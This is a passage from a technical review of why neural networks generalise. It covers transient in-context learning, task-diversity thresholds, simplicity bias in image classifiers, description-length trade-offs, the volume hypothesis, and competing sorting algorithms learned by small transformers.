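Limited storage probably isn't enough to explain this. The base model has roughly 1.6 million weights in its layers. If it could store 3.6 bits per weight, as Morris and colleagues estimated for language models, it would have about 22 bits for each of the 262,144 numbers that define 2<sup>15</sup> tasks. Comparing a prompt with all those tasks in one pass may be harder than storing them. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer simply remembered the tasks imprecisely. They built a predictor that replaced each stored task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the size of the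 clouds to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor.

Adding weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. In modular addition, by contrast, the critical dataset size barely depends on the strength of weight decay. A likely reason is that the general solution in regression has a higher training loss, so the strength of the penalty determines how much extra loss a smaller norm can offset.

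Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, as expected if larger networks can memorise more tasks. Widening the base model did not change its threshold over the range tested.

### General learning that fades

A network can approach a general solution during training and then lose it. Below the threshold, the small regression model first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, towards memorising. The number of steps it took to get closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M<sup>0.47</sup>, so four times as many tasks about doubled the time.

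Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a more striking reversal with images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight labelled characters, then a ninth to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

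Two tests distinguished these strategies. One gave two classes new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt, so only copying from the prompt could work. The other left the relevant class out of the prompt, so only memorised labels could help. In a 12-layer transformer, in-context learning appeared and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before in-context learning had peaked.

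In-context learning declined more slowly when there were more classes, or when the distribution was moderately skewed, with a few common classes and many rare ones. With extreme skew, it never appeared. Greater depth had no consistent effect. Penalising large weights worked best, and at suitable strengths it stopped the decline for the whole run. This suggests that in-context learning needs a smaller parameter norm than memorising the labels, just as the general rule in modular addition needs a smaller norm than memorising the answers. Singh and colleagues call the decline the opposite of grokking because the network moves from the more general solution to the less general one.

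The strategy that takes over combines memorising with copying from the prompt. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer transformer with only two labelled characters per prompt. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. The test prompt swaps the labels and asks about X. In-context learning would give 25, the label now next to X. Late in training, the network answered 24, so it was using the pairing stored in its weights. But when 24 was not in the prompt, the network did barely better than chance. It had memorised which label goes with which character but could produce a label only by copying it from the prompt. The researchers call this strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

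The two strategies share parts of the network. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each character to the label that follows it, and the second layer uses that information to find and copy the right label. During the switch, the second layer changes little, while the first layer stops passing this information along.

Sharing also helps explain why in-context learning appears. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that required in-context learning, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on the ordinary data. The narrower strategy therefore helps build a part that in-context learning needs, and later replaces in-context learning.

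They summarised this in a small mathematical model with a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{mixed}} + \alpha C .$$

L<sub>context</sub> and L<sub>mixed</sub> measure how far each strategy is from complete, and C penalises having both. The two strategies share some variables, and in-context learning is faster to learn. If μ is above zero, in-context learning leaves some loss even when complete, so the mixed strategy eventually replaces it. If μ is zero, in-context learning persists.

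Under the model, in-context learning should stop fading if the labelled example and the character in question are easier to match. In the original data, they were different drawings from the same class, so matching them was imperfect. When the researchers used the same drawing for both, in-context learning lasted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. The test supports their explanation well because the change made in-context learning more accurate without making it the only strategy that worked.

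### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. They treat training as if it were Bayesian inference, in which each strategy starts with a prior probability and evidence then changes the odds. Simple strategies start with higher odds. The memorising strategy starts at a disadvantage because its description has to include every training task, but it fits the training data better, so evidence for it builds up. After N training steps on M tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

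$$\eta(N,M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) \;-\; \ln 2\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

ΔL is the general predictor's average loss on training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. K<sub>mem</sub> and K<sub>gen</sub> are the description lengths of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. The exponent 1 − α comes from how loss falls with training, and it makes evidence accumulate more and more slowly. β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ scales the evidence. The network's predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e<sup>−η</sup>) on the memorising one.

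Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. Later the loss term can overtake it. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{\ln 2\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With invented values of 0.5 for α, 50 for the complexity term at the top of the fraction and 0.1 for the loss difference at the bottom, the switch comes at 500², or 250,000 steps. Doubling the complexity term moves the switch to one million steps. If the extra tasks also halve the loss difference, it moves to four million. So the time to memorisation should grow faster than the number of tasks, and it could become infinite if the two predictors became indistinguishable on the training tasks.

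Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, classification and estimating the mix of colours in an urn from a sequence of draws. They fitted α, β and γ to some combinations of N and M, then used the fitted values to predict the network's outputs on others. The average R² for regression was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Average agreement for classification was 0.92, and the average rank correlation for the urn task was 0.97. In the urn task, the time to memorisation did grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two points departed from the prediction.

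The slower M<sup>0.47</sup> growth in regression is consistent with this, because it describes the moment when the network comes closest to ridge regression, whereas N* marks the later point at which the network is equally close to both predictors.

The fit is impressive for three parameters, but they must be refitted when the task or network changes. For example, β falls as the network gets wider, so complexity counts for less and memorising starts sooner. This matches the higher thresholds of larger models in the earlier regression experiments, but the theory doesn't explain why width has this effect. In three of the classification settings, the researchers also had to multiply the estimated size of the general predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

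Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only makes a network more general. They compare the network's distances to the general predictor, ridge regression, and to the memorising one. Suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart, and the network is 4 from ridge regression and 9 from the memorising predictor. If further training reduces these distances to 3.5 and 7.5, the network has moved closer to ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues reported. But it has moved even more towards the memorising predictor, so a relative measure running from 0 (general) to 1 (memorising) rises from 0.25 to 0.30. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern with 256 and 512 regression tasks and expect such networks to memorise eventually. Their prompts were longer and less noisy than those in the original experiment, so the result doesn't show what would happen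 in that experiment with 2<sup>15</sup> tasks.

### One threshold or two

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give a reason to expect that some networks never memorise. They used sequences that move at random among ten states. Each task is a table of the probabilities of moving between states. A two-layer transformer could either recognise which training table produced a sequence or count the moves in the prompt, and counting also works for new tables.

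They found one threshold at about 94 tables. With fewer tables, the network went straight to memorising, while with more it learned to count moves first. The threshold depended on which circuit formed faster. Slowing learning in only the general circuit, which counts moves, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which table was in use sped up memorising and raised the threshold tenfold. Slowing the general circuit left the architecture and available strategies unchanged, so this is strong evidence that speed can decide which strategy forms first.

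Just above that threshold, the network eventually switched from counting to memorising. The wait before this switch grew so steeply with the number of tables that Gibson and colleagues infer a second threshold, beyond which the network never switches, though no finite run can show this directly. If the pattern holds, halving the remaining distance to the second threshold makes the wait about four times as long. They attribute the second threshold to limited capacity, since the network seems unable to encode and retrieve so many tables reliably.

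*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a simpler explanation of early generalisation. It finds that the general solution is close to a simplified version of the memorising one, much as the first few terms of a series approximate a complicated function. A network learning to memorise would then pass through the general solution without any separate pressure towards it, and that solution would fade only because the network had finished fitting the training tasks. This agrees with the view that training starts simple and adds complexity. Raventós and colleagues tested for underfitting by training their small model four times as long, but the threshold didn't move. Underfitting is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though a much longer run could still end in memorising.

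### Exactly solvable models

In simpler networks, researchers can calculate the effect of task diversity instead of estimating it from training runs. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed regression with a single attention layer without the usual softmax and calculated how much larger the error is on new tasks than on training tasks. With very many, very long prompts and no noise, this gap is 1 − k/d times the variance of the target, where k is the number of tasks and d the number of input dimensions. It reaches zero when k equals d. The ideal memorising predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close the gap.

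The full transformers of Raventós and colleagues also had thresholds that grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about 2<sup>14</sup> tasks at 8 dimensions to 2<sup>16</sup> at 32. But these thresholds are far higher than the linear theory's, which would be about eight tasks in eight dimensions. The linear model has only 72 adjustable numbers at that size, enough to store nine tasks, so it could never memorise thousands.

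Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the whole course of training for a similar one-layer model. They rewrote the weights as a set of independent components z<sub>i</sub>, each of which follows

$$z_i(t) = e^{-\Lambda_i t} z_i(0) + \left(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)\frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}$$

Both Λ<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> come from the training data, and Λ<sub>i</sub> also includes weight decay. Each component moves from its starting value to its final value b<sub>i</sub>/Λ<sub>i</sub>, and components with larger Λ<sub>i</sub> converge faster. In ten dimensions, with ten training tasks, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell throughout training. The formula predicted both curves closely.

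In this model, the same equation can produce two opposite effects of training when only the data changes. The model can't explain why a network switches from one strategy to another, because its loss has a single minimum when weight decay is present. Each task also appears in only one training prompt, so adding tasks always adds data. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of prompts separately, and found that extra prompts help on one side of the threshold and hurt on the other.

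### What real pretraining adds

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks and could count them. Internet text comes with no list of tasks, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text collection into tasks or measure its diversity, so we can't use their threshold to estimate how much variety a language model needs.

The number of tasks may also be the wrong measure of diversity. A thousand regression tasks that all depend on the same two of eight input directions are less varied than a thousand that use all eight. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, therefore define diversity as the number of separate directions the tasks cover. In their linear-attention model, greater diversity of this kind improved generalisation and shortened the early period of training in which the loss barely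 falls.

The new tasks were also much like the old ones. A network that matches ridge regression is general over linear tasks drawn from one bell curve, but it may not be able to learn a curved relationship from a prompt. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the work to nonlinear targets that depend on one direction in the input. Increasing the pool from 24 to 192 tasks again narrowed the gap between seen and unseen tasks, but these networks were trained on such targets from the start.

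Language models also train on many kinds of task at once, and they need to remember facts as well as learn from prompts. In 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, the penalty that preserved in-context learning left the network with little or no memory for labels. They did not test large language models, but they suggest that the fading of in-context learning had not been documented in those models because language has many distinct words with very uneven frequencies. Both properties delayed fading in their experiments. If they are right, developers who train small models for unusually long could lose in-context learning without seeing any sign of it in the training loss.

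## Image classifiers: simple features first, complex ones when the data justify them

An image classifier can use many features, from the average colour of the picture to the shape of a wing. Some simple features predict the label correctly most of the time, but some complex ones are more accurate. Image classifiers are therefore useful for testing whether networks rely on simple features at first and use more complex ones as training continues or the training set grows.

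### Simple statistics first

The first-order statistics of a set of images are the average values of single pixels, and the second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together (their covariance). Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once. Recognisable shapes depend on these higher-order statistics.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested whether networks use these statistics in order. They built three imitations of the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. For the first and crudest, they fitted a multidimensional bell curve to each class and drew images from it. These images had the right averages and covariances but no other structure. The second and third sets came from image-generating networks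 and captured more of the higher-order statistics, the third more accurately than the second.

The researchers trained the same 18-layer convolutional network on each set, starting from the same initial weights, and tested it on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on bell-curve images was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs, so information in the photographs beyond averages and covariances made no difference to test accuracy during that period. With the two better imitations, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

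Four other architectures showed the same order, including a vision transformer, which has no convolutions. A network already trained on another large photograph collection, whose weights were large and strongly correlated, also went through the same sequence, only faster. This is evidence against the idea that the order arises because random initial weights blur the inputs so much that only low-order statistics matter at first.

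A perceptron, a single neuron that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows how the sequence arises. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 1 on each of two independent measurements, and the variance within each class is 4 for the first measurement and 1 for the second. Early in training, the weights follow the difference between the averages, so both measurements count equally. Later, the weights move towards that difference divided by the variance, a ratio of 0.25 to 1, so the perceptron relies mainly on the less noisy measurement. This widens the gap between the classes from 0.89 to 1.12 standard deviations. In the case Refinetti and colleagues analysed, fourth-order statistics then improved the weights further.

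During training, the perceptron uses increasingly detailed statistics of the data, but its function doesn't become more complex because its boundary between the classes is always straight. The experiment therefore supports the claim that networks grow in complexity only in the sense that they use more detailed statistics.

Two networks can also be equally accurate for different reasons. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, avoided this problem by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they changed the photographs of one class, such as aeroplanes, just enough to give them the averages and covariances of another class, such as trucks. The pictures still showed aeroplanes, so a network that relied on shape would answer "truck" far less often than the 10% expected from guessing. After 1,024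 training steps, one modern convolutional network answered with the borrowed class more than 40% of the time.

In another test, they generated images that had the right low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images with only first-order information than on images with second-order information. On some datasets, some networks were temporarily more accurate on images whose pixels were drawn independently than on real test photographs. By the end of training, after 65,536 steps, accuracy on the artificial images had fallen, often to below chance. The fall was small for handwritten digits, probably because averages and covariances are enough to produce a recognisable digit. Network size made little difference.

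Belrose and colleagues explain the order by expanding the loss around the average input. For a single input x with mean μ, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)] = \mathcal{L}(\mu) + \frac{\mathcal{L}''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{\mathcal{L}'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \cdots$$

Each order of statistics has its own term in the Taylor expansion, and the divisors (2, 6, 24 and so on) grow quickly, so higher-order statistics contribute little until training has made the corresponding derivatives large. This gives a reason to expect networks to learn lower-order statistics first, but it doesn't prove that they will, because it assumes that the higher derivatives start out at moderate size.

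They found a similar sequence in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on artificial text that matched real text only in how often single tokens (words or pieces of words) or pairs of tokens occur. The loss on this text reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. It later fell again in the larger models, apparently because they had learned to infer the text's statistics from the prompt.

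### When the growth stops

Complexity need not keep growing once the network fits the data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that two-layer networks with very small initial weights rely on a limited set of features. During the early and middle stages of training, the neurons that matter cluster around a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of neurons, so adding neurons does not add features.

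They examined data in which each class forms two clusters on opposite sides of the centre, so that no straight line separates the classes. These data have four such directions. Under an assumption about how a four-neuron network converges, which they checked by experiment, a much larger network ends up with these four features and loses the rest. In a network they trained with 4,096 neurons, almost all the neurons lined up with the four directions.

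A test on images also suggests that networks can lose features late in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov placed a handwritten digit above each CIFAR-10 photograph, using the same digit for every photograph in a class, so the digit alone was enough to predict every training label. They then paired digits and photographs at random and checked whether a simple linear classifier could identify the photograph's class from the network's last-layer features. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, while a network trained on the photographs alone reached about 90%. Between epochs 64 and 256, the linear classifier's accuracy dropped by about eight percentage points. When the researchers removed the penalty on the classifier's weights, its accuracy held up but its weights grew much larger, so the information about the photographs had become fainter but was still there.

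This evidence suggests that complexity grows while the simpler solution still makes errors, then levels off or falls. The transformer that learned modular addition followed the same pattern, and its estimated complexity fell once it had learned the rule. No simple feature is enough to classify ordinary photographs accurately, so complexity can keep growing for most of training.

### Simple features that mislead

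Stopping at the simplest sufficient feature can be harmful, as *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* argued early on. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. A feature needs one piece if all its low values belong to one class and all its high values to the other. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

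The networks relied only on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the alternatives. The researchers made one-tenth of its values uninformative, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while each of the banded features could still predict the label perfectly. The networks did worse than they could have even on new data of the same kind, so simplicity bias can reduce ordinary test accuracy as well as accuracy out of distribution.

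Relying on one feature also makes networks overconfident, because they give a confident answer even when every other feature points to a different answer. Small changes to an input can also easily make them misclassify it, since the examples lie close to the decision boundary. Two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, did not solve the problem on these datasets.

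Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. Nobody can list all the features in ordinary photographs and rank them by simplicity. The experiments show that the bias can be extreme, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### How many examples a complex rule needs

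How long a network should put up with an imperfect feature depends on how many examples it has. Marty and colleagues make this precise by writing the description length of N labels as a *two-part code*, with one part for the model and one for correcting its predictions. The expected cost in bits is

$$C(N) = L + N\,d$$

L is the number of bits needed to describe the model. d is the average number of extra bits per label that the model costs compared with the best possible predictions. Any randomness that no model could predict adds the same amount to every total, so it drops out of the comparison. A complex model with a larger L but a smaller d becomes cheaper than a simple one at

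$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{d_{\text{simple}} - d_{\text{complex}}}$$

An image classifier could sort photographs into water birds and land birds in three ways. A shortcut uses water in the background. A robust rule uses the bird's feet, feathers and beak. An environment-specific model also uses incidental details to identify where each photograph came from, then applies whatever pattern links pictures and labels at that place. In an example with invented numbers, the shortcut requires 100 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per example, the robust rule requires 1,000 and 0.05, and the environment-specific model requires 10,000 and 0.

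| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 180,000 | 54,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 |

With fewer than 3,600 examples, the learner adopts the shortcut. Between 3,600 and 180,000 it adopts the robust rule, and above 180,000 the environment-specific model. This last switch improves predictions on photographs from familiar places but can make them worse in new ones, so collecting that much data of the same kind would be a mistake if the aim is to recognise birds anywhere.

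The kind of data matters as well as the amount. If photographs from more varied places meant that the shortcut needed 0.55 bits per example, the robust rule would overtake it at 1,800 examples instead of 3,600. Marty and colleagues also suggest that earlier training on other data could reduce the bits needed to describe a complex rule, because the network would already contain part of it. If the robust rule needed only 280 further bits, it would overtake the shortcut at 720 examples. Such training might also reduce the bits needed to describe the environment-specific model, which would lower the upper limit of the range in which the robust rule is favoured.

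The trade-off resembles the one Wurgaft and colleagues describe for in-context learning, except that the number of examples takes the place of the number of training steps.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a network that had to decide whether coloured handwritten digits were at least 5. The images came from two environments. In one, red meant a high digit and green a low one, and in the other the colours were reversed. When three-quarters of the images came from one environment, colour was a simple shortcut that gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always gave the right answer.

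To create a solution more complex than the robust one, the researchers made the environments equally common, so that colour alone didn't predict the label. They also reversed 15% of the labels, so that shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Finally, they replaced the last column of pixels in every image with a watermark, one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorised the watermarks could tell which environment an image came from and then infer the label from the colour. This method could be right every time, because the colour matched the label even where the label was reversed.

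To apply the theory, the researchers had to estimate a description length for each solution. They trained networks on versions of the data in which only one feature was informative, using increasingly large training sets. At each size, they measured how much worse the network predicted new labels than it would after full training, and they added up these shortfalls. For example, if the shortfall was half a bit on each of the first 1,000 examples and zero afterwards, the description length would be about 500 bits.

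To find when the network switched features, they scrambled one feature at a time in the test images and noted the training-set size at which the network began to depend more on the complex feature than on the simple one. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes were close, with a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable caused the network to switch to shape at a smaller training-set size. Reversing more labels caused it to switch to watermarks at a smaller size, while adding more watermark patterns delayed that switch. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate training-set sizes, as the theory predicts.

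The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually. This is probably because each candidate solution in the theory uses separate features, while a real network can combine them. The experiments also covered only small networks with two hidden layers.

The estimate of description length also calls for caution, because it depends on how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn a feature. "Simple" here therefore means "learnable by this kind of network from few examples". The test shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one the network will rely on when it could use either. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that networks prefer short programs in general.

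The theory also suggests a limit to the earlier finding about the feature that was right 95% of the time. One-tenth of its values carry no information about the label, so relying on it takes 0.1 extra bits per example. A complex rule that took 1,000 more bits to describe would make up the difference after 10,000 examples. If Marty and colleagues are right, a large enough training set should have led those networks to the better features, and the bias was extreme only for training sets below the crossover size.

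*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes detecting shortcuts with a network too small to learn the intended solution. This could expose the 100-bit shortcut in the example, but it would probably miss the environment-specific model, which fails in new places despite being more complex than the robust rule. A simpler solution is also not always a crude shortcut, since a simpler algorithm can generalise worse even in sorting numbers, the subject of the next section.

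### Architecture or gradient descent

Simplicity bias may come from the network's architecture. On this view, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so almost any method of fitting the data would find one that does. Researchers call this the *volume hypothesis*, where volume means how much of the space of possible weights each kind of solution takes up.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2018 that networks with random weights strongly favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues developed the argument with their functions on strings of seven binary digits. They drew 100 million random weight settings for an untrained network and recorded which function each one computed. The probability of getting a function f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K:

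$$P(f) \propto 2^{-\alpha K(f)}$$

In a typical network, α is close to 1. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2<sup>K</sup>, which cancels the fall in each function's probability, so a random weight setting is about as likely to give a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. If α were 0.8, the two effects would not cancel, and functions of complexity 100 would together be 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000, times as likely as functions of complexity 10.

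So even a strong preference for simple functions can be too weak, which explains why the network with eight times wider initial weights did badly. Its simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that gradient descent could not compensate for their number.

Fitting the training data rules out some functions but doesn't change the relative odds of the rest. Mingard and colleagues could therefore estimate, without using gradient descent, how complex the functions found in training should be. Their estimates captured the main trends across different kinds of targets and training sets. This is better evidence for the volume hypothesis than the effect of wider initial weights, because those weights also change the course of training, not just the odds. Wider initial weights also hurt generalisation on handwritten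 digits and CIFAR-10, but those tasks were too large for the full calculation.

Mingard and colleagues do not rule out a contribution from gradient descent. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard finds that training approximates random sampling in wide networks, but that this breaks down when networks learn new features. In a simplified network with discrete weights, weight decay made the preference for simple functions stronger than it was at the start of training.

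The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to draw random weights, without gradient descent, until some fit the data. Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that this "guess and check" method generalised about as well as gradient descent. But Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that comparison and found that guess and check generalised worse, most clearly in wide networks.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, settled the matter for a simple model. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of weighted sums of its entries. The true table has low *rank*, which means that a few patterns generate all its rows. In a 5 × 5 table of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row, so nine numbers determine all 25 entries. The network represents the table as a product of matrices,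 one for each layer:

$$W = W_d\,W_{d-1}\cdots W_1$$

Guess and check provably gets worse as the layers get wider, until it is no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. In a very wide network, each entry of W is the sum of many random contributions, so the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Matching the known sums then gives no information about the rest of the table. The advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Under suitable conditions on the sums, gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the table in a two-layer network of any width. Here the volume hypothesis is false, and the general solution depends on gradient descent.

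Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, one direction comes to dominate the product. If each layer stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten layers would stretch it 1,024 times as much. Random deep products are therefore close to rank one, and the probability that guess and check fails falls at least as fast as one over the depth. In experiments on 5 × 5 tables with 15 known sums, guess and check improved with depth and got worse with width, consistent with the proofs.

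The result for depth assumes that the true table has rank one, which is exactly what a deep product favours, and it doesn't cover networks with nonlinear layers. The result for width covers some nonlinear networks, but not those with ReLU, the most common nonlinear function. Neither proof applies directly to image classifiers, but together they rule out a single answer for all networks, because the bias comes from the architecture in one case and from gradient descent in the other.

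Random guessing also has no intermediate stages, so the volume hypothesis can't by itself explain why networks use averages before covariances. That order has to come from how gradient descent changes the weights. Tsoy and Konstantinov likewise derived their small set of features from gradient descent with small initial weights.

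## Sorting numbers: two algorithms that fit the same data

The simpler of two solutions is not always the more general one, although people often assume it is. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Some networks learned to do this without mistakes using only one of their two attention layers, while others used both. Only those that used both could also sort much longer lists.

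The network receives the numbers in random order and writes them out from smallest to largest, one at a time. After writing 20, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 20. A single attention layer can do this, but the researchers gave the networks two, each with one head. They left out the usual signals for each item's position because these make longer lists harder to handle. All the networks received the same training lists in the same order, so only their initial weights could account for the differences between them.

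To find out which layers each trained network used, the researchers removed only its second attention layer. The share of lists sorted correctly stayed at 100% in some networks and fell to about zero in others. Removing only the first attention layer reduced the share to zero in every network. The researchers call networks that don't need the second attention layer *single-stage* and those that do *two-stage*.

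### How the two solutions sort

An attention layer gives each earlier item in the sequence a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on a weighted average of information from those items. When a single-stage network has just written 20, most of the weight usually falls on the next number in sorted order, but some falls on larger ones. On average, about 3.6 items have a weight above 4%. The network can give the right answer even when the largest weight is on the wrong number, so Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that attention only narrows the choice and later layers complete it.

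This becomes difficult when the numbers are close together. Suppose the weight on each number above the current one is proportional to e<sup>−d/10</sup>, where d is its distance from the current number. This rule is invented, but it shows the problem. After 20, the weights are:

| Rest of the list | Next number | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 51, 66 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 21, 22, 23 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

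In the first list, the weight on 51 would have to be about five times larger to exceed the weight on 35. In the second, an error that made the weight on 22 only 11% larger would put it above the weight on 21.

Single-stage networks did fail on lists of consecutive numbers, even at the training length. Training gives them almost no practice at this. If 16 numbers come at random from 1 to 256, they will all be consecutive about once in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> lists. But close numbers become common as lists grow. For K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

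$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

and the share of gaps equal to one is K/N on average. With 16 numbers from 1 to 256, the average gap is about 15, and 6% of gaps are equal to one. With 128 numbers, the average gap is 2, and half are equal to one. A list of 256 contains every number, so every gap is one.

Two-stage networks divide the work by gap size. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most of these networks could no longer sort whole lists but still found the next number if it was exactly one larger. The researchers also forced one layer's attention onto a wrong number and checked whether the network then gave that number as its answer. Redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the answer. Redirecting the first layer's direct influence on the output sometimes worked at a gap of one but almost never at a gap of 20. The second layer therefore handles large gaps, which may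 let the first specialise in small ones.

The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. When the current number was 250 and the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a particular larger number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between 250 and that number, though it rarely went beyond about 300. On typical gaps, the second layer put its largest weight on the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. At eight times the training length, the first layer of a two-stage network spread its attention over about 3.1 numbers, compared with 8.7 in a single-stage network.

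The length of the training lists also matters. Every two-stage network trained on lists of at least 16 numbers sorted the longest lists almost perfectly, but none trained on shorter lists sorted them perfectly. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers could sort consecutive numbers because they had seen many small gaps. But longer training lists made large gaps rarer, so errors appeared at smaller gaps than before.

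### Finding the minimum and giving change

Single-stage networks generalised better than two-stage networks at finding the smallest number in a list, even though this is the first step of sorting. Gatmiry and colleagues again trained the networks on lists of 16 numbers, this time from 1 to 4,096 with repeats allowed. Two-stage networks did worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists.

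Single-stage networks had more trouble with duplicates. If the second-smallest number appears n times, each copy attracts some attention. For the minimum to receive more weight than all the copies together, its attention score must exceed theirs by more than ln n (about 2.3 for ten copies). The researchers suggest that a second layer helps with such cases. Longer lists also contain more duplicates, so their explanation works only if crowding near the minimum does more harm than duplicates do.

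The third task was giving change by always using the largest coin that fits. With coins of 2, 7 and 20 and a target of 36, the network should write the remainders 16, 9, 2 and 0. As in sorting, networks that depended more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins. But the networks did not fall into two clear groups, and the link with generalisation was weaker.

In all three tasks, each solution handles some cases badly, and how well it generalises depends on whether longer inputs contain more of those cases.

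### What the initial weights decide

Small changes to the initial weights controlled which sorting solution emerged. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 networks at each setting on numbers from 1 to 128. When both layers started with weights of scale 0.01, 26% of the networks became two-stage. Raising the scale of the second layer to 0.013 increased that share to 100%, while raising only the first layer to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. A likely reason is that larger initial weights give a layer larger gradients, so it learns sooner. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second.

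Harder tasks also produced more two-stage networks. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Making the internal vectors wider had the opposite effect. For numbers up to 256, every network was two-stage at width 32 and none was at width 80. The researchers suggest that a wider network can distinguish numbers using smaller weights, which are easier to reach when training starts from small weights.

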